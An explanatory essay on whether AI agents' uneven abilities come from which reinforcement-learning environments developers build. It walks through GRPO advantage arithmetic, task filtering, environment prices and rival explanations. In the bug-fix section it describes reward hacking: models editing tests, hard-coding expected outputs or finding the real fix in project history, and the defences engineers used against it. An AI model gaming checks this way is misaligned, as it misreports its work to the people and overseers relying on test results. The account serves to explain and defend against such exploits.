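# Do the uneven abilities of AI agents reflect which training environments developers chose to build?

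## How language-model agents are trained in reinforcement-learning environments

A language-model agent is an AI system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to work towards a goal in steps. The model reads an instruction, issues a command to a computer, reads the result and picks the next command, repeating this until it submits its work. These agents have jagged capabilities, meaning that their strengths and weaknesses differ sharply from a human's. An agent may write software at an expert's level but fail at something most people find easy.

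One proposed explanation for AI agents' uneven abilities is the way developers train them. Beginning with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, AI companies have used reinforcement learning to train their models on large collections of tasks that a computer can mark, first in mathematics and programming and later in office work. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If this training makes a model good mainly at what it practised, then its uneven abilities reflect which tasks developers chose to build.

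Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, and found that the terminology was not yet settled. Barber and Denain use *environment* to mean the actions open to the model and whatever determines the effects of those actions, such as files, installed software or a simulated website. A *task* is one objective inside an environment, and consists of an instruction and a *grader*, which is the test, program or judging model that scores an attempt. An *attempt*, which researchers also call a "rollout", runs from the instruction to the score. A copy of a spreadsheet program can have hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often has only one.

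### From a bug report to a score

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample instruction in which the model must resolve a bug report from GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. According to the report, the function for merging two tables in pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data, drops data without warning. The model must not change the test files unless the report concerns them.

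The environment for such a task is a container, a sealed-off miniature computer, with the project's code from before anyone fixed the fault. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model three basic tools, one to run commands, one to view and edit files, and one to submit. The model might search the code for the merge function, read the file, write a short script that reproduces the fault, change a few lines and run the script again. If the error is still there, it revises the change. Most of the solved attempts in the paper's data took between 20 and 60 turns.

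Once the model submits, software records the difference between the old and new code (a patch) and applies it to a clean copy of the project. Then the grader runs two groups of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests reproduce the bug, so they fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code. The *pass-to-pass* tests cover features that already worked and should still work. The score is 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise, so a patch that fixes the merge function but breaks an unrelated feature scores 0, the same as no patch.

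Developers draw such tasks from public code repositories, which hold a long record of past repairs, many with tests attached. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure used at the developer Reflection. An agent takes a project at the version before a known repair, works out which other software the project needs, and writes the grader. A separate check then confirms that the grader rejects the old code and accepts the repaired code. *GLM-5* (2026), which documents another developer's model, describes a similar procedure for real GitHub issues.

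A grader can pass that check and still be flawed. Its tests may require something the instruction never mentioned, such as a particular function name, or fail to check much of what the instruction asked for. Reflection's engineers used two more agents to look for such defects. One searched for reasonable solutions that the tests would wrongly reject, and the other tried to write incomplete solutions that the tests would wrongly accept.

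Tests that accept wrong solutions encourage *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the grader without doing the task. The model may edit the tests, write code that only returns the expected outputs, or look up the actual fix in the project's later history. Song and colleagues disabled the commands that display that history. Reflection's engineers deleted the history, ran the grader in a separate container, and had a judging model inspect the patches that passed; flagged patches got no credit for correctness. They had to keep updating the judge's instructions during training because the model kept finding new exploits. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to such exploits was the most important mark of a good environment.

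### One training step

A score of 0 or 1 for a single attempt carries little information, since a 0 could result from a hard task or a poor attempt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, addressed this with a method called *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO ("policy" means the model under training). The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. An older method needed a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should go. Using the group's average instead saves a great deal of computation. GRPO is still in use, and Reflection's engineers trained Beam with a variant of it.

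Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the pandas bug and two of them pass all the tests. (The attempts differ because the model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random.) The scores are two 1s and six 0s. For each attempt the training program computes an *advantage*:

advantage = (score of the attempt − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation measures how far the scores spread around the mean. When every score is 0 or 1, it is the square root of mean × (1 − mean), here √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

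The training program then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of every token in the two successful attempts, scaled by 1.73, and to lower the probability of every token in the six failures, scaled by 0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same number, so if a successful attempt began with a long detour through the wrong file, the update reinforces the detour along with the repair. Only comparison across many attempts can separate the two. Using one number per attempt is crude, but it makes the method easy to extend. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that where an environment gives only a pass or a fail at the end, a formula designed for single answers to maths questions works unchanged for a long sequence of actions.

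DeepSeek's version limits the update in two ways. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model. The slightly changed model then attempts the next batch of tasks.

The same arithmetic gives these results for other outcomes:

| Successes in 8 attempts | Mean score | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
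|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, so *AgentMath* (2025) includes a small constant there to prevent division by zero and make the result zero. No attempt is better or worse than the others, so there is none to imitate or avoid. The comparison does not change the weights, and the computing time spent on the attempts is wasted.

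Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general statement. Write *s₊* for the average direction in which the weights would have to move to make the successful attempts more likely, and *s₋* for the same average over the failures. For pass-or-fail scores the update from one task is then exactly

update = standard deviation × (*s₊* − *s₋*)

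The standard deviation in the table is therefore also the strength of the lesson. A task on which the model succeeds half the time teaches most, and the effect fades towards both ends. (The proof concerns the first update after the attempts and sets the two brakes aside.)

### Which tasks teach anything

If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts will all succeed or all fail, making the group useless for training, is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With eight attempts, this chance is less than 1% for a task the model solves half the time and 66% for a task it solves one time in twenty. If the model can never solve the task, every group is useless, however many attempts it contains.

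Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small, old model, solved each one in 64 tries. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Groups of 64 reduce that to 17%, but a larger group doesn't help with the 7% of problems the model solved every time or the 4% it never solved. These figures are for one fixed model. Bay and Yearick also simulated training in a very simplified form, where each problem has a single adjustable number, and the share giving no signal kept rising as the simulated model mastered more of the problems.

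Tasks become less useful for training as a model improves, so developers have to keep supplying new ones near the edge of what the current model can do. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, partly because a rate of zero may mean that the task is impossible. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. When Song and colleagues ran strong models several times on each of the real bugs in their collection, most were ones the models either always fixed or never fixed, and the team excluded both kinds from its training examples. Reflection's engineers began with several million tasks and kept just under a million.

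Developers' decisions about which domains get environments, how many and how good (*environment selection*) affect the weights at this step. The formula works the same way for tax returns as for bug fixes, but a domain gets a useful training signal of its own only if somebody has written tasks for it, the grader can tell good work from bad, and the model sometimes succeeds. Without all three, the domain gets no such signal, however well the learning method might have worked there.

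In this family of methods, a group of attempts with identical scores produces no update, but this is not true of all reinforcement learning. Bay and Yearick mention a variant that compares each score with a fixed constant, so that eight failures do produce an update. Partial credit also breaks ties, as does a length penalty like the one Reflection's engineers used, which gives the shorter of two correct solutions a higher score. When all eight solutions are correct, though, the length penalty trains the model only to be brief.

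### What comes before reinforcement learning

A model that never succeeds at a task needs another kind of training before reinforcement learning can help. Liu and colleagues found this with SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where an agent carries out experiments by text command. Llama-3.1-8B's score stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, so they had to train it on expert demonstrations first.

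Commercial developers do this on a far larger scale, in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and other data. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 35% were English web pages, 35% computer code, and 24% scientific and technical material. *Mid-training* follows, using a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data that often includes worked solutions. Reflection devoted 45% of the main part of this stage to coding skills and 30% to science and mathematics. After a short phase that taught Beam the format of answers and tool commands, Reflection began reinforcement learning, in which Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks.

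The training stages overlap. According to Barber and Denain, developers also use successful attempts from environments as examples in mid-training, so an environment can shape a model without any reinforcement learning taking place in it. Coding made up a large share of Beam's training from the start. A model's strength at programming alone is therefore weak evidence of what its reinforcement-learning environments contributed.

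### How far practice carries, and the bitter lesson

How an agent performs on tasks outside the training pool depends on generalisation, and Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds. *In-domain generalisation* is improvement on new examples of the kind of task the model trained on, as when an agent practises shopping on one website and gets better at shopping on another. *Cross-domain transfer* is improvement on tasks with substantially different tools, situations or goals, as when practice at shopping helps with mathematics. They add that much of the published evidence for generalisation from reinforcement learning is for the in-domain kind.

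The line between in-domain generalisation and broad transfer is partly a matter of convention. Liu and colleagues count SciWorld and ALFWorld, a simulated household, as different domains, although they describe the two as involving similar manipulations of objects. The distinction still matters a great deal, because with broad transfer a developer could build environments for a few convenient subjects and expect agents to improve in the others too, whereas if agents generalised only within a domain, they would tend to be weaker wherever environments were missing.

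Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit growing computing power, above all search and learning, eventually far outperform methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he writes, built-in knowledge helped for a while and then held progress back. He concludes that researchers should give AI systems only the means to make discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

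Hand-built environments can bring hand-built knowledge back into training, even though GRPO itself looks like the sort of method Sutton had in mind, since the grader in the pandas example checks the result and contains no advice on how to repair a merge function. Go's rules already define the legal moves and the winner, and a computer can play as many games as its owner can pay for. An expense report has no such rules, so somebody has to use their knowledge of the subject to decide what a good one looks like and write that down in a form a machine can check. It is unclear how much of this work must stay human, because agents at Reflection already build many of the environments, though people designed the pipelines and chose the domains.

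## The claim that uneven abilities record developers' choices, and its rivals

To teach a model, GRPO needs tasks, graders and enough early success. Coding has long had all three, but much other work has lacked at least one. Explanations of jagged capabilities differ over why other work has lacked them, and over how much the lack would matter if the model were a better learner.

### Practice and verification

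In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy writes that someone in the 1980s trying to predict which jobs computers would take over should have asked whether a programmer could write down the rules of the job, as with typing or bookkeeping. Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla, thinks the question now is whether a model can practise the job. Practice needs an environment that is *resettable* (the model can start again), *efficient* (it can make many attempts) and *rewardable* (some automatic process can score any attempt).

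The pandas bug meets all three conditions, but a merger negotiation meets none, because nobody can restart it, it takes months, and the two sides would disagree about the score. Karpathy writes that ability at such work has to come from imitation, which he considers a weaker method, or from other training that happens to generalise. He thinks this is why models have improved quickly at mathematics, code and puzzles with right answers, but lag in creative work, strategy and common sense.

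A task is *verifiable* if a computer can check the result quickly and reliably. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He starts from the observation that checking a solution can be much easier or harder than producing one. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A diet of bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

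Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The score ranks solutions by degree.

The last property helps because, in GRPO, partial credit breaks ties between failed attempts. Wei's own explanation is that a task with these properties allows many highly informative updates to the model.

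Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks (standard public tests) that people have proposed, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. This supports his claim less than it appears to, because the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Wei himself notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, adds that benchmarks are verifiable environments almost by construction, so developers can train towards them. Wei also offers no scale of verifiability, which he would need to support the word "proportional". And because his claim covers only tasks that are possible to solve, almost any failure could be explained by saying the task was impossible.

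He writes in his essay that people can make a task more verifiable by doing some of the work in advance. A competition problem becomes trivial to mark once somebody has written the answer key, as does a programming exercise once somebody has written thorough tests. Verifiability therefore depends partly on the task and partly on the effort people have put into making it checkable, which is important for the question of developers' choices.

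### What developers care about

Verifiability alone does not explain which abilities models have, because they have failed at tasks whose answers are very easy to check. For a long time they miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, contrasts AI's ability to outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam with its tendency to lose at tic-tac-toe, a game whose result a few lines of code can check.

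Karpathy took up this puzzle in April 2026 at a conference held by the venture-capital firm Sequoia. He said the best models of the time could restructure a program of 100,000 lines, yet would advise someone who wants to wash a car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. In the transcript, Sequoia's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he attributes jaggedness to some combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. In his view, developers build more environments for abilities that are worth more money, such as coding. He supposes that they left out many other verifiable environments because few customers would want the skill.

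Karpathy also attributed the large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a huge amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had added to the pretraining set. Many people had taken the improvement for general progress. Karpathy was recalling something he had read online and gave no figures. If he is right, the example supports the claim that developers' choices matter, but the choice concerned pretraining data, not a reinforcement-learning environment.

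Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives a rough formula for the size of a spike in ability:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

An AI model wrote the summary from Karpathy's talk and earlier posts, and he said only that he had read it and found no glaring mistakes, so the formula is best read loosely. Nobody has measured its terms, and two of them overlap because, by Karpathy's account, economic value works by attracting developers' attention. Still, multiplying the terms implies that a spike needs all of them. Letter-counting, for example, was highly verifiable but had almost no economic value.

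Karpathy applies the same reasoning within coding. Agents write programs that work but are often bloated, repetitive and awkwardly organised. When he tried to get a model to keep simplifying a small program of his, it couldn't. He guesses that training includes no reward for elegance, or a poor one. He sees no fundamental obstacle and says the labs "just haven't done it yet".

This kind of explanation can become circular if developers' priorities are inferred from what a model does well or badly. Testing it requires a measure of developers' attention that doesn't depend on the results, such as spending, or the number of environments built before the ability appeared. Karpathy's advice to company founders suggests another test. He told them that in a verifiable domain the big developers have neglected, a small firm could build its own environments, train a model on them and get something that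 works pretty well. If small firms often tried this and failed, that would count against his account.

### Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes the same facts as evidence about the models' ability to learn. Developers pay a supply chain of companies to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argues that teaching these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that human-level AI is not near if they won't. He points out that people don't rehearse every piece of software they might need.

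Patel finds the clearest case in robotics. With a little training, a person can operate today's robots remotely and do useful work with them, so the hardware is already good enough for a human-like learner. Developers don't have such a learner, so they have to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry. Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the money spent on experts' worked examples to "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Expert systems were programs, popular in the 1980s, for which engineers wrote down specialists' rules by hand.

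One reply is that developers need this laborious training only to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher does not need a consultant's skill with slides, yet developers teach models that too.

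Another reply is that even if a model could learn a skill on the job, teaching it once in training is cheaper than having every copy learn it again for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but objects that most jobs depend on things particular to one workplace. He describes a dinner attended by an AI researcher and a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. The researcher said that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel agrees but thinks the answer misses the point, because nobody will pay for a separate training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then for every other small task like it.

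Patel also infers what developers believe from what they buy, but this inference is weaker. Teaching a profitable skill makes sense whether or not a developer expects future models to learn it unaided. Suppose a set of spreadsheet environments costs $10 million and brings in an extra $2 million a month (both figures are invented). It pays for itself in five months, so a developer should buy it whether they expect models to pick up spreadsheets unaided in three years or never. The same reasoning applies to the consultant's slides, which can also help pay for unrelated research.

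The choice between "soon" and "not soon" also leaves out gradual progress, which Patel himself expects. He predicts that developers will release early forms of continual learning (the ability to keep learning while in use) within about a year, and that human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years. Pre-taught skills would then lose value slowly. Practice in many different environments might even make models quicker to learn new ones, though this cross-domain transfer would have to be tested. If it does occur, the supply chain Patel describes would help produce better learners.

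### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that training environments explain jaggedness may be making either of two claims. The *weak claim* is that models are better at what they practised in those environments than they would otherwise have been. The *strong claim* is that environment selection is the *binding constraint*, the input whose increase would raise ability most. If the strong claim is true, a developer with more money should spend it on more and better environments before trying to improve the learning method.

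Patel accepts the weak claim, since his dilemma depends on it, but rejects the strong one because he thinks what is missing is a learner that needs less preparation. Karpathy's position is between the two. His remark about elegant code is an example of the strong claim, but he also criticizes the training method. In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called reinforcement learning terrible and everything else much worse. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety group, mostly dismisses the idea that better environments will make progress faster than its existing trend.

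Reed comes closest to the strong claim. He writes that AIs become good at what they have the chance to practise and that jaggedness is mainly a product of the training data. He cites the start-up Mechanize, which describes each of its environments as a week's work by one engineer to fix one observed failure in a leading model. He argues that if reinforcement learning generalised well, the companies would have shown it by now, though he allows that he may be underrating how well it generalises. But he doubts that developers are free to choose what agents practise, because he thinks that the practice material for most valuable work does not yet exist and that companies will get it only by putting agents to work in the real economy.

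### Other explanations

Reed's doubt leads to the main rival claim, that *some tasks are hard to grade by nature*. It takes years to learn what a diet does to people, and no engineer can shorten that. Reed gives an economic version of the point. Customers reveal whether a product is good by whether they buy it, and that information doesn't exist until the product reaches them, so a simulation cannot supply it. Karpathy replies that people can make almost anything verifiable to some extent, and he imagines a council of AI judges for writing. In his view, tasks differ in how much time and money grading takes rather than in whether they can be graded at all, so the dispute depends on how large those differences are. If a decent grader for tax advice costs three times as much as one for code, leaving it unbuilt is a business decision. If it takes ten years of court rulings to find out which advice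 was sound, developers have little choice.

*Pretraining data is uneven* too. Programmers publish their code and its history of corrections, but for most occupations the internet holds descriptions and advice and few records of the work itself. Reed writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", a round of start-up investment. He compares training on such data to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model that has read a lot of strategy advice for the board game Dominion can write more of it without being able to win. On this view, models would be good at coding even if nobody had built an environment for it. Pretraining on code also gives reinforcement learning more early successes to build on.

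Another possible explanation is that *models lack memory or continual learning*. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so it loses what it works out during a task unless something saves it as text for the model to read again. Patel says that workers face a hundred small tasks a day that require judgement and knowledge learned on the job, and that these tasks change daily. If the lack of continual learning is the main cause, agents should struggle with such work even in coding, where they have practised most. Reed counters that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to test any method of continual learning before they could develop a good one, so a shortage of practice would still be part of the explanation.

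Finally, *people are the standard against which AI's abilities look uneven*. Karpathy's review of 2025 includes a drawing in which human intelligence also has spikes, but in different places from AI's. People find it easy to walk across a crowded room and hard to multiply nine-digit numbers, and a pocket calculator would have the opposite profile. Any measure of unevenness depends on the baseline its designers choose. Using a human baseline helps explain why a model's profile looks strange, but not why the profile changes from one version to the next, since people have stayed much the same in the meantime.

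These explanations can all be true at once, and some overlap with developers' choices. If Karpathy's chess story is right, uneven pretraining data can itself be a developer's choice.

### A toy model

Some simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. The numbers are invented. A model has a score in coding, in bookkeeping and in video games, and its developer has 10 units of training to spend and puts them all into coding. Each unit adds a fixed number of points to coding and, if there is any transfer, a fixed number to each of the other two:

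coding score = start + 10 × gain per unit

score in each other domain = start + 10 × transfer per unit

| Case | Start (coding / bookkeeping / games) | Gain per unit in coding | Transfer per unit | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without transfer | 20 / 20 / 20 | 5 | 0 | 70 / 20 / 20 |
| Practice with transfer | 20 / 20 / 20 | 5 | 3 | 70 / 50 / 50 |
| Head start from pretraining | 60 / 20 / 20 | 1 | 0 | 70 / 20 / 20 |

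The model that practised without transfer and the model with a head start finish with identical profiles, but environments account for all 50 points of the gap between coding and the rest in the first model and for 10 in the second. Final scores alone are therefore not enough to identify the cause of a profile. Scores from before the training would distinguish the two models, but developers rarely publish those.

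In the first case, the gap also has two causes, lopsided practice and poor transfer, and it needs both. If transfer were 5 points a unit, the same as the gain in coding, the model would end at 70/70/70, and the scores would not show that the developer chose coding. If the developer had split the units equally and there were still no transfer, every score would end near 37. It therefore makes no sense to ask which of the two causes really produced 70/20/20.

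The question about the binding constraint can be answered because it concerns the next step. Suppose the model scores 70 in coding and 20 each in bookkeeping and games, and bookkeeping would respond to practice as coding did. Five more units of training in bookkeeping would then add 25 points. Suppose the same money could instead buy a better learning method, and the developer repeats the original ten units of coding practice with it. If each unit transfers 1 point to both bookkeeping and games, they gain 20 points in total, and the environments are the better purchase. If each unit transfers 3 points to both, they gain 60, and the method is much the better purchase. The strong claim is about how many points the same money adds when spent on environments or on methods, which differs between domains and can change over time.

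Difficulty in grading also changes the result. If the only available grader for bookkeeping is so unreliable that a unit of practice adds half a point, 10 units would raise the score only from 20 to 25. Until someone tries training agents in a domain, we can't tell from a low score whether the domain is neglected or intractable.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they predict beyond final scores. For each kind of evidence, the table compares the strong claim with the rival that differs from it most.

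| Evidence | If environment selection is the binding constraint | If a rival is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and prices | Good environments for weak domains cost about as much as those for coding, and developers had commercial reasons to put them off | *Hard grading*: graders for weak domains cost far more, or nobody can make them reliable |
| Capability profiles | Models do badly even on easily checked tasks if nobody trained for them | *Uneven pretraining*: strengths follow the amount of recorded work in each field |
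| Timing | An ability rises soon after developers start training for it, and seldom before | *Uneven pretraining*: it rises with each new pretrained model, whether or not anyone trained for it |
| Training experiments | Adding environments raises ability more than changing the learning method does | *Weak learner*: with the environments held fixed, a better method brings the larger gain |
| Unfamiliar games | Models play badly until they practise similar games, then improve fast | *Missing memory*: better note-keeping helps without any new training |
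| Benchmark audits | Scores rise more on public tests that developers train towards than on fresh tests of the same skill | *Uneven pretraining*: the excess comes from test answers that leaked into the pretraining text |
| Field studies | Agents do well on real work that resembles their training tasks | *Missing memory*: agents struggle wherever a job depends on local knowledge, in coding too |
| Machine-learning research | Deliberate environment building brings gains across the whole field | *Hard grading*: gains come where a score arrives quickly, and stop at choosing which question to study |

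If agents' abilities look uneven because they are compared with human abilities, much of the unevenness should shrink or shift when researchers change the baseline, regardless of what developers have trained the agents to do.

Most of these observations share a weakness. Developers build environments for tasks that customers will pay for and that models already sometimes complete. Ability therefore leads developers to build environments, as well as resulting from them, and finding the two together doesn't show which came first. Knowing when each appeared helps, but experiments help more because the researcher decides what each model practises.

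## What interviews and prices show about which domains are cheap to train in

Prices can help show whether developers neglected a domain or found it hard to grade. Developers publish very little about what they pay, so most of the evidence comes from people who sell environments and some from people who buy them.

### The people behind the figures

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people around the start of 2026, nine on calls and nine in writing. They worked at environment start-ups, at the largest AI developers and at newer ones such as Cursor, which makes a code editor. All are anonymous, and Barber and Denain don't say how many were sellers and how many were buyers.

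Anonymity let people talk about confidential contracts, but it also means that outsiders can't check their figures. Sellers also have an interest in the answers, because they earn more if developers believe that good environments are scarce and cheap ones wasteful. A price is more credible when buyers and sellers both report it. One founder said that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a researcher at a newer developer confirmed the range. Two founders independently said that developers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use, but both were sellers.

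Sellers also don't always know how customers use their environments. One founder, asked whether customers used them for reinforcement learning or for collecting worked examples, said it would be hard to tell. Sales figures are therefore a rough guide to where developers use reinforcement learning.

### What one task costs

Two other sources cover prices. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the market for environments. (This is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), written for Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates the computing cost of training on one task.

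| Item | Price | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| Contract between a seller and a developer | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain's interviewees |
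| Computing to train on one task | About $2,400 | Erdil and colleagues |
| One biology experiment | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Kourabi and Patel |

The copy of Slack, a workplace messaging program, costs $300,000 to build, but a developer can use it for many tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, that cost comes to $1,000 per task, compared with $67 for a $20,000 copy of a website. Somebody still has to write each task, which brings the total for one task in the Slack copy to between $1,200 and $3,000. Spending less on a copy can lower its quality. A researcher at one developer told Barber and Denain that people often get an AI model to throw together a buggy website, and that many useless environments exist for this reason.

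Erdil and colleagues reached $2,400 by assuming that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, their forecast for a year ahead. At $15 per million tokens, the price to customers of the model Grok 4 at the time, an attempt costs $7.50 and a group of 64 attempts costs $480. They also assumed that a developer uses each task five times across research and production runs. With the 100,000 tokens per attempt they considered typical in August 2025, the total for all five uses would be $480.

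In an AI Alignment Forum thread, the commenter jsd quotes another participant's much lower estimate of the computing cost of a hard software task, $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Part of the difference arises because the higher estimate values computing at the price customers pay, which makes sense only if the developer could have sold them that computing time.

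The difference affects how much a developer should pay for quality. Erdil and colleagues argue that anyone who spends $2,400 on computing for a task would be foolish to spend only $100 on the task itself, because a poor task wastes the computing. They predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars a task within about a year. If a task costs $1,000 to write and its share of the software copy costs another $1,000, then $2,400 of computing is more than half of the $4,400 total. If computing costs $100, which is within the lower estimate's range, it is about 5% of the $2,100 total, and wasting it matters much less.

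Difficulty also has a price. Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time, the bottom of the range that interviewees considered useful. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 64 is

1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 0.73

The other 27% of groups contain only failures, and with a pass-or-fail grader the model learns nothing from them. At $480 a group, the developer pays about $660 on average for each group that contains a success. Using 128 attempts raises the chance of at least one success to 92% but doubles the cost of the group. If the model never succeeds, the developer may have to pay a second expert to solve the task without seeing the answer, to find out whether it is possible.

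The table has no line for preventing reward hacking or managing experts, although interviewees considered both hard. One founder said a grader needs "many many iterations" of checking before it resists exploits. Another said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was not. Buyers also worry that contractors use language models to write the tasks. One founder said the limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks of the required quality.

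These costs recur as models improve. Jerry Wu, who runs Halluminate, a nine-person start-up that builds environments for financial work, estimates that these environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training the best models (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). At that rate, an environment would have to be 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. Wu benefits if customers believe this, because they would have to keep buying. By contrast, Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as one-time purchases that developers reuse for later models. Both accounts can be right, because a copy of a website can remain useful after the tasks set in it no longer are.

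### Five kinds of work compared

Training in a domain has seven main costs, and some can be low while others are very high.

| Part of the cost | Mathematics problem | Bug fix | Office workflow | Negotiation | Biology experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | None needed | The project's own code in a container | Copies of office software, with realistic files | A model that plays the other side | A real laboratory, or a simulator that approximates one |
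| Reset | Nothing to reset | Start a new container | Restore the original files and messages | Easy with a model, impossible with a real counterpart | Fresh materials for every attempt |
| Time per attempt | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | Minutes with a model, up to months in life | Hours to days |
| Grader | Compare with the known answer | Run the tests | Check the final records, or judge the document | The agreed price is easy to read, the quality of the deal is not | A physical measurement |
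| Setting the difficulty | Pick harder problems | Filter real bugs or plant new ones | Add files, steps or vaguer instructions | Change what the other side wants | Limited by what can be tried in the time |
| Protection against reward hacking | Keep the answer out of reach | Hide the real fix and protect the tests | Close shortcuts in the software and the grader | Stop the agent exploiting the other model's quirks | Guard against faulty instruments and misleading measures |
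| Expert labour | Answer keys, many of which exist | Little, if the repair came with tests | Professionals write tasks and marking criteria | Negotiators judge the outcomes | Scientists and technicians run the experiments |

Mathematics is cheap in every row. Bug-fixing tasks need more engineering, but software can do most of it. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection drawn from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. Fewer than 5% of them (21,336) passed the automatic checks, but the low yield matters little when no human has to read the rejects. Other developers plant new bugs in working code. Even at the lowest price interviewees gave, Reflection's pool of just under a million tasks for training Beam would have cost close to $200 million, which suggests that automated pipelines built most of the tasks for far less.

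Office work has no similar public stock of finished examples, so people have to do more of the work. Finance professionals, doctors and lawyers write tasks, model answers and marking criteria for their own fields. Developers can make some tasks harder at almost no cost, though. The vendor Turing built a calendar environment in which an agent schedules meetings. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded about 90% of the time when the instruction identified the calendars by their exact codes, but only about 40% when it described the same calendars in ordinary language.

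The negotiation column is based on reasoning rather than reported prices, because Barber and Denain's interviewees gave no price for such an environment. The closest they came was to mention growing interest in tasks where the agent deals with a user over several turns. A developer could have a second model play a used-car dealer, which would solve the problems of reset and time by making haggling fast and repeatable. Software could read off the agreed price, but much of the grading problem would remain. The agent might only learn which phrases make that particular model give way, and a low price is a poor measure of a deal between two firms that have to keep working together.

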